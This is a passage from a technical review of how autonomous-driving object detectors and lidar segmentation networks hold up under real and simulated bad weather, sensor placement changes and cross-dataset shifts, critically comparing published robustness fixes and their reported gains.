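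Michaelis and colleagues concluded that performance on artificial corruptions is connected to performance on natural ones. The table supports the direction of that connection, since the fix improved performance in every kind of bad weather and barely reduced it in clear weather. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the fix reduced performance on undamaged images by more, 1.7 points.

The gains are much smaller in real weather, partly because there was less to recover. Rain lowered the ordinary detector's score by only 0.2 points, and Michaelis and colleagues note that images labelled rainy often show no more than a wet road. The share of the loss that the fix recovered is therefore a fairer measure. It was 42% in dense simulated fog and 21% on the artificial corruptions, but only 14% in real snow and 12% at night. Because the fog was simulated, the 42% isn't evidence about real weather.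 Gains of half a point may also be no larger than the difference between two training runs of the same detector.

### Separating robustness from general quality

Michaelis and colleagues also found that a larger network scored about 5 points higher on both clear and damaged COCO images. A network can therefore score higher on damaged images because it is better overall, even if it handles damage no better.

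Effective robustness, the measure of Taori and colleagues described earlier, removes this effect. They fitted a curve *b* to 78 ordinary image classifiers, which predicts the shifted score from the standard one, so that for a model *f*

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - b\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on the standard test usually score 63% on the shifted images. A model with a fix that scores 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of 3 points. If the fix instead raised the scores to 80% and 67%, and ordinary models with a standard score of 80% also reach 67% on the shifted images, the effective robustness would be zero, even though both scores had improved by 4 points.

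Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, including 38 image corruptions and seven natural shifts. The natural shifts were sets of unmodified pictures, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes, objects in a variety of scenes and neighbouring frames of a video. Among models with a fix or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on the newly collected photographs, and so accounted for about 6% of its variation. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted the natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them didn't bring much effective robustness. Training on far more data was the main approach that did, though the best model only cut its drop on the new photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

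None of these natural shifts involves bad weather, so the result doesn't directly contradict Michaelis and colleagues. A classifier that copes with simulated fog wouldn't obviously do better on a new set of clear photographs.

### Gains on damage that resembles the training

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed that studies disagree because some augmentations resemble the corruptions used in the test. A benchmark may forbid training on motion blur, but an augmentation that overlays shifted copies of an image produces a very similar effect. In their first experiment, geometric augmentations like this one made a classifier much better on motion blur, while colour changes did not help.

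To measure the resemblance, they recorded how each transformation changes the features inside a trained network, averaged over many images. They then sampled 100,000 examples from each augmentation scheme and defined the scheme's distance from a corruption as the distance to the closest example. They used the closest example instead of the average because a network can learn from rare cases. When they mixed two kinds of damage in training, the error on one of them stayed low until its share of the mix was almost zero.

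Across 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. But for AutoAugment, a published augmentation scheme, distance did not predict the error on artificial fog, which matters more to driving than most of the other corruptions.

They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that were as unlike the first set as possible. An ordinary network had about the same error on both, 58.1% on the first set and 57.7% on the second. The table gives the reduction in error from each augmentation, in percentage points.

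| Augmentation | Gain on the original corruptions | Gain on the dissimilar ones | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of image changes) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| AugMix (several simple changes layered together) | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Stylised training | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on the original benchmark, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain on the new one. Broad schemes kept more of their gain, presumably because a wider range of image changes is more likely to include one that resembles unfamiliar damage. Stylised training, which Michaelis and colleagues used for detectors, kept a third of its gain.

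Mintun and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found that artificial augmentation helped on natural shifts, while Taori and colleagues mostly found that it did not. The two groups used different corruptions and natural images, and some corruptions may have resembled the natural images more closely than others. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on real images. They name glare as a condition in which a driving system might fail after passing the usual benchmark.

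### Comparing models and comparing gains

Two later studies are more favourable to testing with artificial damage. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested Cityscapes-trained segmentation models on the standard corruptions at middle strength and on ACDC, a dataset of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The two sets of scores had a very strong positive correlation, and the study concludes that researchers need not collect real images of such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis and also finds positive correlations between scores on individual corruptions, such as artificial snow, and scores in the matching real condition.

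These results concern the scores of whole models, and a correlation between scores is weak evidence that gains from a fix transfer. Suppose model A scores 50 on artificial fog and 45 on real fog, and model B scores 60 and 55. A fix could raise model A to 56 on artificial fog and leave it at 45 on real fog. Over many models of widely differing quality, the correlation would remain strong, and a developer could still use artificial fog to choose between A and B. But the developer would overestimate the fix's effect on real fog. Effective robustness avoids this error by controlling for the score on clear images, which neither analysis does.

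Corruption benchmarks are still in use, and augmentation is still the usual fix. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant research direction that consistently improves robustness, meaning performance on these benchmarks.

### Detectors in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

The benefit of any fix also depends on how much real weather lowers detection scores. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without any fix. Boxes counted as correct at 50% overlap. Scores fell by 0 to 3% in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night.

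Performance fell most at night, and the standard corruptions do not simulate night driving, with its headlights, reflections and dark backgrounds. Dense simulated fog had cut Faster R-CNN's score by about half in the Cityscapes test, whereas real fog did not lower the score of the same type of detector here. The difference may come from the density of the fog, the datasets or the scoring, but it shows that a simulation can exaggerate a problem as well as miss one.

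YOLOv8n, the smallest detector, scored 13% lower on pedestrians in fog than in clear weather, but a higher score on buses cancelled this drop in its average. The ACDC fog images contain only 23 buses, compared with 2,134 cars, yet each class counts for a quarter of the score. Without buses, the average would have fallen by about 5%.

BDD100K and ACDC differ in roads and cameras as well as conditions, so part of each drop may be unrelated to weather, although Mahin and colleagues attribute the drops to the change of conditions alone.

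Bad weather also changed how reliable the confidence values were, but only in some detectors. In rain, the average gap between Faster R-CNN's confidence and its actual rate of correct boxes rose from 20 to 28 percentage points. For the three YOLO detectors, the gap stayed near or below 2 points in every condition. A confidence cut-off tuned in clear weather is therefore more likely to fail in some detectors than in others.

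*In Rain or Shine* (Marathe, Walambe and Kotecha, 2022) tested whether training on artificially damaged images improves detection in real bad weather. Common datasets contain mostly clear images, which the paper calls "good-weather bias". The detector scored 74.95 mAP on ordinary photographs but 3.75 on DAWN, a set of 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. Blurring the training images raised the DAWN score to 26.25.

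| Class | Trained on clear images | Trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 | 6 |
| Bus | 0 | 3 |
| Person | 8 | 4 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 92 |
| Mean | 3.75 | 26.25 |

The whole gain comes from bicycles. The mean score over the other three classes fell from 5.0 to 4.3, and the score for people halved. The bicycle score of 92 in storms is higher than the original detector's 79 on clear photographs, which suggests that the test set has very few bicycles or that the scoring went wrong. The result doesn't support the claim that blurring prepares a detector for bad weather. Marathe and colleagues give no clear-weather score for the detector trained on blurred images.

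### Simulating fog and snow in lidar scans

Camera corruptions mostly imitate how damage looks. Lidar simulations can start from the physics of the laser pulse, which makes it easier to separate weather parameters from sensor parameters.

In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues add fog to scans recorded in clear weather and train detectors on the result. This kind of simulation processes each point in four steps derived from the standard equation for the strength of a lidar echo.

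1. Choose the visibility *V*, the distance at which fog leaves 5% of the light. The attenuation coefficient is then α ≈ 3/*V*, or 0.02 per metre when visibility is 150 metres.
2. Weaken the echo from the object. The pulse crosses the fog twice, so a share e^(−2α*R*) of the original echo from distance *R* survives. At 50 metres this is about 14%, and at 100 metres about 2%.
3. Calculate the echo from the fog itself. Droplets scatter some light straight back, and the strongest part of this echo comes from a few metres in front of the sensor, because echoes weaken with distance.
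4. Compare the two echoes. If the object's is stronger, the point stays where it was with a lower intensity. If the fog's is stronger, the point moves to a false position close to the car. If the sensor could detect neither, the point disappears.

Simulated fog depends on the visibility and droplet sizes, but also on settings that vary between lidar models. These are the wavelength, the energy and length of the pulse, the range at which the beam enters the receiver's field of view and the weakest echo the lidar can detect. Suppose that fog cuts the echo from a car door 50 metres away to 13.5% of its clear-weather strength. If the clear-weather echo is ten times the lidar's detection limit, it drops to 1.35 times the limit and is still detected. On a lidar whose clear-weather echo is only five times its limit, it drops to 0.68 times the limit and the point is lost. A developer who simulates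 fog with the first lidar's settings would therefore train a detector for the second lidar on points that the second lidar would miss.

How to simulate weather is itself uncertain. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares a common approximation of fog based only on visibility with a calculation that uses droplet sizes. Accuracy for cars in dense fog was about 10% lower with the droplet-size calculation, but the two methods gave comparable results in moderate fog.

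Hahner and colleagues report that training on simulated fog significantly improved detection in real fog on the Seeing Through Fog dataset. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) applies the same approach to snow. Its simulation scatters random flakes in the plane that each laser sweeps, works out which beams they intercept and changes those measurements accordingly. It also models the wet ground that snowfall often leaves. Detectors trained this way did better in real snow than detectors trained on clear scans or with competing simulations, with no loss of performance in clear weather. For cameras, Michaelis and colleagues cite Volk and colleagues (2019), who trained on images with simulated rain and reported better detection in real rain.

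These are direct measurements of gain in real weather, so they are better evidence than a correlation between scores. They do not show that the gain would survive a change of lidar. To test that, a developer would have to simulate the weather with one lidar's settings and test on another.

### Random damage to lidar scans, tested in real weather

Simulating each kind of weather separately takes a lot of work, so another approach is to damage the lidar scans at random. In *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted between 20% and 80% of the points in a training scan and shifted the rest by small random amounts, because bad weather removes and displaces points. They trained a network to label every point in clear-weather scans and tested it on SemanticSTF, which contains real scans in fog, rain and snow.

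Strong damage can also teach the network something false, because a car that has lost most of its points may look like a bush but is still labelled "car" in the training data. Li and colleagues train a second, small network on clear scans to learn which mistakes the main network normally makes. Where the main network's output on a damaged scan does not fit these patterns, they assume the damage has made the label unreliable and replace it with the closest familiar pattern.

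| Training | mIoU in clear weather | mIoU in real bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| No added damage | 62.7 | 31.4 |
| Light damage | 61.2 | 37.6 |
| Moderate damage | 59.7 | 38.0 |
| Heavy damage | 55.5 | 37.1 |
| Random strength | 60.4 | 38.7 |
| Random strength, with label correction | 62.5 | 41.3 |

Training with heavy image damage lowered mIoU by 7.2 points in clear weather and raised it by 5.7 in bad weather. If a point of mIoU matters equally in both, a car would have to spend more than 56% of its time in bad weather to see a net benefit. For light damage, the threshold is about 20%. The label correction nearly removes the loss in clear weather.

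The full method added 9.9 points in real weather but only 5.9 on a benchmark of artificial corruptions. With a second network design, the gains were 12.0 and 2.2. Stylised training on camera images showed the opposite pattern. One likely reason for the larger gain in real weather is that the untreated network already scored 53.0 on the artificial corruptions and had less to recover there. The SemanticSTF scans also come from different roads than the training data, and deleting points at random may help with unfamiliar roads as well as with snow.

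The average gain was 9.9 points, but results varied widely between classes. The score for cars rose from 67.1 to 88.3, while people stayed at about 45 and trucks fell from 38.5 to 29.0. Motorcycles and motorcyclists accounted for about a third of the total gain. The oracle, trained on labelled scans from SemanticSTF, scored zero on both classes because they are so rare there, which makes it a weak reference. The method closed 42% of the gap to the oracle over all 19 classes, but only about 26% when those two are excluded.

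### Cleaning the image before detection

A developer can also repair the detector's input instead of changing the detector, for instance by removing rain streaks or fog from the image. Michaelis and colleagues cite three such studies from 2018 and 2019. One restored the quality of rainy and foggy images, and the other two removed rain and reported higher recognition rates. Michaelis and colleagues object that each method removes one kind of distortion and doesn't generalise to others. A rain remover would therefore help only in rain, and the car would have to detect when it is needed.

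How closely a method's output resembles a clear photograph is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it. Michaelis and colleagues compared two measures of image change with the share of its score that a detector kept. The first was the average change in pixel values, and the detector tended to keep slightly more of its score when this change was larger (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave edges intact, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels but harms detection badly. The second measure, structural similarity, is closer to human judgement of image quality. The detector tended to keep more of its score when similarity was higher, as expected, but the correlation was only 0.48.

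A restoration method tuned to reduce pixel error could therefore mostly repair damage that the detector tolerates. It could also smooth away a distant pedestrian along with the noise, much as the snow filter described earlier deletes cars seen by a 32-beam lidar. Cleaner images may well improve detection, but confirming this requires running the detector on both the damaged and restored images. The same test is needed in clear weather, where a restoration step that always runs has nothing to repair and can only do harm.

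### Control and realism

Artificial tests can show that damage caused a drop in score, because the clear and damaged images show the same street at the same moment. If a fix then raises the score more on damaged images than on clear ones, it counteracts that damage. A comparison between BDD100K and ACDC cannot isolate the effect of weather, because the datasets also differ in roads and cameras.

These controlled tests apply only one kind of damage at a time. Real rain brings wet roads with reflections, spray from other vehicles, drops on the lens and less light, often all together. Testing every pair of the 15 standard corruptions, at every combination of strengths, would add 2,625 versions of each image and still leave out reflections. The usual benchmarks also damage each image separately, although a drop on the lens stays in place from one frame to the next. They score detected boxes but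 don't measure whether a missed object would affect the driving. Tests that add damage while the car drives address this last problem.

Bad-weather recordings allow similar control if clear recordings from the same cameras and roads exist. Subtracting the fix's gain in clear weather from its gain in bad weather then shows how much it helps with weather in particular. The stylised-training test on BDD100K comes closest to this because its clear, rainy and snowy images belong to one dataset. In that test, the fix gained at most 0.6 points in bad weather.

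## Tests in which only the sensors change

To measure the effect of the sensors alone, researchers need the same scene recorded through two sensor setups, or at least recordings from one region with one set of labelling rules. Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D*, tried to separate the effects of sensor, location and weather on lidar detectors. Several studies since then have kept the scene or the region fixed and varied the sensors' position, their number or how much they record.

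### The same streets from an SUV and a subcompact

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One simulated vehicle carries two sets of six cameras, one positioned as on a typical SUV and the other as on a typical subcompact. The subcompact's cameras are 50 cm lower, 90 cm closer together from front to back and 20 cm closer from side to side. Both sets have the same lenses and record the same moments, so the traffic, light and labels are also identical.

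Six camera detectors, trained on views from either the SUV or the subcompact, lost an average of 19.6 points of mAP when tested on the other car's views. The loss was roughly the same in both directions. Detectors trained and tested on the subcompact's views scored 3.4 points lower than those trained and tested on the SUV's. Retraining cannot recover this difference, which arises because a nearby car hides more of the road from a low camera.

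Mounting a camera half a metre lower can make a detector overestimate distances. Suppose the SUV's camera is 1.6 metres above the road and the subcompact's is 1.1 metres. From the subcompact, the point where a car's tyres touch the road 20 metres away appears as far below the horizon as a point 29 metres away did in the SUV's training images. A network that estimates distance from this cue alone would place the car 9 metres too far away. The detectors in the study also receive the cameras' calibration, so their errors were smaller, but the average position error of detected objects on the subcompact still rose by 0.34 metres.

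### Which camera detectors lost least

The loss depended heavily on the detector's design. BEVFormer lays a grid over the ground around the car, and the grid stays in the same place when the cameras move. It uses the calibration to find where each grid cell appears in each image, and collects the image features there. BEVFormer and its single-frame version, BEVFormer-S, lost 7.2 points on average over both directions.

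BEVDet estimates a depth for each part of the image and projects its features onto the ground. It lost 12.5 points on the subcompact and 18.6 on the SUV. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR have no grid. They start from guesses about where objects might be and refine each guess in several steps. Embacher and colleagues suggest that these refinement steps overfit to the training cameras. StreamPETR, which also uses information from earlier frames, lost 37.3 points on average.

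The detectors did not all receive images of the same size, which could account for part of the difference. But DETR3D and BEVFormer had the same input resolution, and DETR3D lost about twice as many points as BEVFormer.

### Re-rendering the training images

The fix in this study converts the training images to the new car's viewpoint rather than changing the detector. It uses a neural radiance field, a network trained on images of one scene to predict the colour and density at any point in space. The software computes each pixel of a new image by adding up these predictions along the pixel's line of sight.

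1. For each driving sequence, train a scene model on the images from all six cameras. The labelled 3D boxes separate moving objects from the static background, so each car or pedestrian moves with its own box.
2. Render the original views and compare them with the original images, to check that the scene model is good enough.
3. Move the virtual cameras to their positions on the new car and render the scene again.
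4. Train the detector on the new images with the old labels.

Step 1 takes about 1.5 hours per sequence, or more than 1,000 hours for the 700 training sequences. When Embacher and colleagues replaced the labelled boxes in that step with a method that learns by itself which parts of the scene move, moving objects came out distorted from the new viewpoint.

The table gives mAP on the subcompact's views. The last column gives the closed gap, using a detector trained on the subcompact's own simulated images as the oracle.

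| Detector | Trained on subcompact views | Trained on SUV views | Trained on re-rendered views | Closed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 | 78% |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 | 70% |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 | 82% |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 1% |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 13% |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 23% |

On average the fix recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points lost, but it recovered 27.5 points for StreamPETR and almost none for BEVDet. The gain on one detector therefore does not reliably predict the gain on another, even when the scene and the sensor change are the same.

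The viewpoint explains little of BEVDet's result. BEVDet scored 24.6 on the original SUV images after training on images re-rendered from the SUV's own camera positions, compared with 44.2 after training on the originals. The other five detectors lost only 4 to 6 points in this test. BEVDet scored 38.3 when the training and test images were both rendered, so it seems to have learned something specific to rendered images.

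For BEVFormer, the benefit of the right viewpoint only slightly outweighed the harm from rendering. The fix raised its score by 1.3 points, which could be chance because each setting has only one score. BEVFormer with no fix still outscored every detector of another design with the fix, so a developer choosing between applying the fix and switching to BEVFormer would gain more by switching. Embacher and colleagues tested the fix only for the change from the SUV to the subcompact.

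### A robotaxi's lidars and a bus's lidars

Researchers can compare lidar setups without a simulator if one company runs two kinds of vehicle in the same region. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) uses recordings from a robotaxi and an autonomous bus in Japan, labelled under the same rules. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam units that cover its blind spots. The bus has 40-beam and 64-beam units at the front, rear and front corners, because a roof lidar would leave large blind spots beside and behind it. Both vehicles merge the points from all their lidars into one cloud.

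In their detector, an encoder turns raw points into features, a backbone and a neck extract spatial patterns from those features, and a head outputs the boxes. They train the whole network on data from both vehicles, then freeze the encoder and head and retrain only the backbone and neck for one vehicle. They reason that the head can stay as it is because the objects and labelling rules don't change, while a new sensor layout changes the spatial patterns. They keep the encoder because they consider the incoming points similar on both vehicles, although they describe sensors with different beam counts.

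The table shows the results on the bus.

| Training | mAP | AP for buses | AP for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data only | 53.1 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| Taxi data, then bus data with automatic labels | 52.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |
| Taxi data, then 10% of the labelled bus data | 61.8 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Taxi data, then all labelled bus data | 64.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 86.6 | 63.9 |
| Both together, then backbone and neck on bus data | 65.6 | 89.5 | 62.6 |

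Retraining all four parts of the network gave 65.1 mAP on the bus, just half a point less than retraining only the backbone and neck. Those two parts hold about 95% of the weights, so retraining them is nearly a full retraining. Retraining only the head lowered the score by 1.3 points.

A small amount of labelled data from the new vehicle was enough for most of the gain. With a tenth of the bus recordings, the taxi detector came within 0.2 points of the 62.0 scored by a detector trained only on the full bus data.

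However, about 85% of the total gain came from detecting buses, and the score for pedestrians fell. Without any fix, the taxi detector detected pedestrians better on the bus's data than the final model did. The taxi and the bus also recorded different scenes, so some of the improvement in detecting buses may come from differences in the buses they encountered rather than differences between their lidars.

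### From one lidar to several

Most public lidar datasets come from cars with a single lidar on the roof, but many newer vehicles carry several high-resolution units. A single lidar produces rings centred on the car, with at most one return in each direction. Several lidars produce overlapping rings with different centres, and one may record the side of a parked van that is hidden from another.

Uecker and Zöllner (2024), in *From One to the Power of Many*, study networks that learn to label points from single-lidar scans and then run on multi-lidar cars. They introduce a measure of invariance, or how little a network's internal features change when the lidar setup changes, and use it to estimate how well the network will work on another setup. They also design two augmentations for training on single-lidar scans. On simulated and real data, the augmentations made the features more invariant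 and improved results on other lidar setups.

The measure needs no labels, so a developer could use it to choose settings for a new car. But it can't replace a test of accuracy, because a network that computed the same features for every scan would be perfectly invariant but useless.

### Lidars in unfamiliar positions

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held with the IROS robotics conference in 2025 that tested many fixes on the same task. Its five tracks attracted 143 teams. In the sensor-placement track, teams had to build a lidar detector that works with mounting positions absent from its training data, without retraining for each one. The scans came from CARLA, and the baseline was BEVFusion-L, the lidar-only version of the fusion detector BEVFusion.

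| Entry | Main changes | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 60.5 |
| LRP | Describes local shapes instead of absolute positions, near the car | 78.4 |
| Point Loom | Merges successive scans, mixes placements in training, averages over altered copies of each scan | 76.5 |
| Smartqiu | Merges successive scans, mixes placements in training | 74.3 |
| DZT328 | Rebuilds each scan as if from a lidar in a standard position | 72.6 |
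| seu_zwk | Combines several representations of the points with motion cues | 72.4 |

Kong and colleagues call the winning margin an 18% relative improvement, but it is 17.9 points, or about 30% of the baseline score.

The winning team, LRP, argued that detectors take a shortcut by learning where objects usually appear relative to the sensor. Its method replaces each point's coordinates with the average position and spread of the points around it, so the network has to recognise shapes. Beyond 30 metres, the points are too sparse for this, so the system uses an ordinary detector.

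Several entries also merged successive scans, which gives any detector more points. This step alone raised Smartqiu's score from 60.5 to 72.9, and mixing sensor placements in training added only another 1.4. The baseline did not merge scans, so the leaderboard doesn't separate better handling of new sensor positions from better detection in general. The weak source-only models that Kay and colleagues criticised cause a similar problem.

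Point Loom tested its changes on both familiar and varied lidar placements. They raised the score from 87.9 to 90.4 on familiar placements, a gain of 2.5 points, and from 63.0 to 74.6 on varied placements, a gain of 11.6. The gain was more than four times as large where the lidar had moved, so the changes did more than improve the detector generally. However, the familiar placements left less room for improvement, which may exaggerate the contrast.

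The track ranked entries by mAP, which ignores velocity estimates. A planner needs an object's velocity as well as its bounding box to predict, for example, whether a cyclist will cross the car's path. LRP's average velocity error was 2.57 metres per second, worse than the baseline's 2.25 and more than four times Point Loom's 0.58. Point Loom would have beaten LRP on the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading, velocity and other attributes.

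### From cars to drones and robot dogs

Another track moved the lidar much farther. Teams were given labelled scans from a car and unlabelled scans from a drone and a four-legged robot, and had to detect objects in the drone and robot scans. *Perspective Invariant 3D Object Detection* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset. A drone looks down on the scene and a four-legged robot looks up at it, and both move less steadily than a car.

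On the robot dog, the baseline averaged 35.0 AP over cars and pedestrians, and the winning team, Visionary, reached 58.5. The baseline had already been adapted by self-training, so the 23.5-point gain is measured against a system that already had one robustness fix. Visionary trained on six public driving datasets, then found the ground in each scan and rotated the points to make it level. The team attributes 5.1 points to this levelling step.

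A second team, DUTLu_group, tilted the training scans at random to imitate an unsteady platform. This added 14.5 points for cars, and self-training on the unlabelled scans added another 11.0. Random tilting had mixed results in the camera tests of Wang and colleagues, but it seems to suit this task because the target platforms tilt.

The successful entries in both tracks mostly either made the input depend less on how the lidar was mounted or trained on many mountings. Kong and colleagues conclude that training procedures often brought larger gains than small changes to the network. The evidence for this is weaker in the drone and robot-dog track, because its platforms also operate in different surroundings.

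### Automatic labels compared with feature alignment

Three of the better entries in that track trained on pseudo-labels, the boxes that an existing detector assigns to unlabelled data. They scored between 54.3 and 55.7, while an entry that used the feature-alignment method *UADA3D* scored 44.0. The *UADA3D* entry used a lighter detector, so these scores don't compare the two approaches fairly.

Yang's (2026) master's thesis at TU Delft, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, compared two adaptation methods on the same detector, UniBEV, which combines camera and lidar but can also run on either alone. Yang trained UniBEV on nuScenes with all 32 lidar beams, then removed 24 of them and left the camera images unchanged. Both methods use the camera to guide retraining of the lidar encoder and keep the rest of the detector frozen.

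- For pseudo-labels, the camera branch predicts boxes, and the software discards those with low confidence. The lidar encoder then learns to produce the remaining boxes from eight beams.
- For feature alignment, a separate network first learns to predict 32-beam lidar features from camera features. The lidar encoder then learns to match those predicted features from eight beams.

| Lidar and fix | mAP, lidar alone | mAP, lidar and camera |
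|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 58.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 beams, no fix | 17.6 | 39.1 |
| 8 beams, feature alignment | 18.6 | 36.8 |
| 8 beams, pseudo-labels | 19.9 | 43.1 |

Pseudo-labels did better in both columns, but neither method recovered much of the performance lost with fewer beams. For lidar alone, the thesis reports relative gains of 13.1% and 5.6%, which amount to 2.3 and 1.0 of the 40.6 points lost. The study has no detector trained with true labels on eight beams, so we can't tell from it how much of that loss any fix could have recovered.

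Feature alignment failed mainly on precise positions, because distances estimated from camera images are imprecise, and so are the features predicted from them. When Yang ran the detector directly on the predicted features, average precision for four classes of object was 70.1 if boxes could be up to 4 metres off, but 11.2 if they had to be within half a metre. Real 32-beam lidar features scored 79.2 and 63.3 at the same two thresholds.

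Pseudo-labels from a camera have the same weakness, as the pedestrian scores show. Retraining the lidar encoder raised pedestrian AP from 38.6 to 47.0 at a matching threshold of 4 metres but lowered it from 29.7 to 23.6 at half a metre. The retrained encoder therefore found more pedestrians but located them less accurately. The average position error over all classes rose from 0.44 to 0.61 metres, and NDS for lidar alone fell from 39.5 to 37.4 even though mAP rose.

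Pseudo-labels had lowered the taxi detector's score on the bus by 1.1 points. One possible reason for the difference is that the taxi detector already scored 53.1 on the bus, so errors in the pseudo-labels could easily outweigh what it learned from them, especially for small objects. Yang's lidar branch had fallen to 17.6, and its labels came from a sensor that the change had not affected. Before retraining, a developer could check whether the pseudo-labels are more accurate than the current model on a small labelled sample from the new vehicle.

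Yang also retrained the encoder on the original detector's training recordings, but with fewer beams. On unfamiliar streets, the camera's labels would probably be worse.

### Sensor fusion as a fix

Adding a camera to a lidar system is itself a robustness fix. In Yang's figures, the camera added 6.0 points with a 32-beam lidar and 21.5 points with an eight-beam lidar. Judged this way, fusion does what a robustness fix should by helping most when conditions are worst.

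Fusion's advantage over the better single sensor, however, shrank when lidar beams were removed. With all 32 beams working, fusion beat the lidar by 6.0 points. With eight beams, the camera was the better sensor, scoring 35.0 alone, and fusion beat it by 4.1 points.

| Sensors available to the detector | mAP | Loss from the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and 32-beam lidar | 64.2 | – |
| 32-beam lidar, no camera | 58.2 | 6.0 |
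| Camera and 8-beam lidar | 39.1 | 25.1 |
| Camera, no lidar | 35.0 | 29.2 |

This detector depended mostly on its lidar. Losing the camera lowered its score by 6.0 points, while losing three quarters of the lidar's beams lowered it almost as much as losing the lidar entirely. Even with fusion, the detector was still vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, although it did far better than lidar alone.

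How much fusion depends on one sensor varies with the detector and the kind of damage. Yang cites a large benchmark in which camera damage usually hurt fused detectors more than lidar damage did, even in simulated weather, and another study in which weather affected the lidar more than the camera. An earlier study by Yang found that lowering the camera's resolution barely affected the fused detector. A developer who tests fusion only with a damaged camera might wrongly conclude that it is also robust to lidar damage.

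A fix that helps one sensor may also fail to help the fused system. Feature alignment improved Yang's lidar branch by 1.0 point when the branch ran alone, but lowered the fused score by 2.3 points. The fusion layers were frozen and had learned to combine camera features with the original lidar features, so changing the lidar features could disrupt fusion even where the lidar branch itself had improved.

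Yang's detector has no radar, so it can't be used to test Waymo's reason for carrying one. Such a test would need to remove or degrade each of the three sensors in turn and compare the fused detector with the best model that uses only the remaining sensors. The radar-camera tests in the next section change the whole dataset, not just the sensors.

### Changes that a fixed scene excludes

Embacher and colleagues moved the cameras but kept the lenses, image processing and number of cameras the same, and the simulator supplied exact calibration. BEVFormer uses that calibration to project its grid into the images, so its advantage could shrink on a real car whose cameras have shifted slightly since they were last calibrated. The scenes include night and cloud but no rain or fog, and Embacher and colleagues leave bad weather and wide-angle or telephoto lenses to future work.

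Removing beams from a recorded scan has similar limits. The remaining beams keep the power, wavelength and accuracy of the original lidar, whereas a cheaper eight-beam unit might also have a shorter range or miss weak echoes.

Sensor changes can also interact with the environment. The re-rendering fix might recover most of the loss by day but much less at night, when headlights and reflections are harder to reproduce. An average over all scenes would hide this difference. Kong and colleagues note that sensor and environment changes often occur together in practice and call for benchmarks that combine them.

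Sensor differences may account for only part of the performance detectors lose between public datasets. Tanaka and colleagues point out that their taxi detector still scored 53.1 mAP on the bus, while published methods for adapting detectors from Waymo Open to nuScenes without nuScenes labels score below 20 mAP over three classes. The two cases differ in classes, beam counts and labelling rules, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much location and labelling add to the loss.

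## Tests across datasets from different places and cars

In tests across datasets, researchers train a model on one public dataset and run it on another. The comparisons of sensor setups kept the scene or the region the same, but here the country, traffic, weather, sensors and labelling rules all change together. A company that brings a new car to a new city faces much the same combination of changes. However, the score does not show which change caused a drop in performance.

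### How the tests work

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of how well lidar detectors transfer between datasets. They converted KITTI, Argoverse, nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo Open to a common format and kept only the part of each scan that the front camera covers. They trained the same detector, PointRCNN, on each dataset and tested every version on all five. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the car's true box (intersection over union) was at least 0.7.

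A detector trained on KITTI scored 12.3 AP on Waymo, while the same detector trained on Waymo scored 67.9. Both scores come from the same test data, so the gap is not due to one dataset being harder than another. When trained on nuScenes, the detector had a bird's-eye-view AP of 40.7 on nuScenes, 71.4 on Lyft and 68.2 on Waymo. Waymo's lidars put about ten times as many points on a car as the nuScenes lidar, so cars in Waymo are probably easier to detect. A developer who compared only the nuScenes score with the Lyft and Waymo scores would conclude that changing datasets did no harm.

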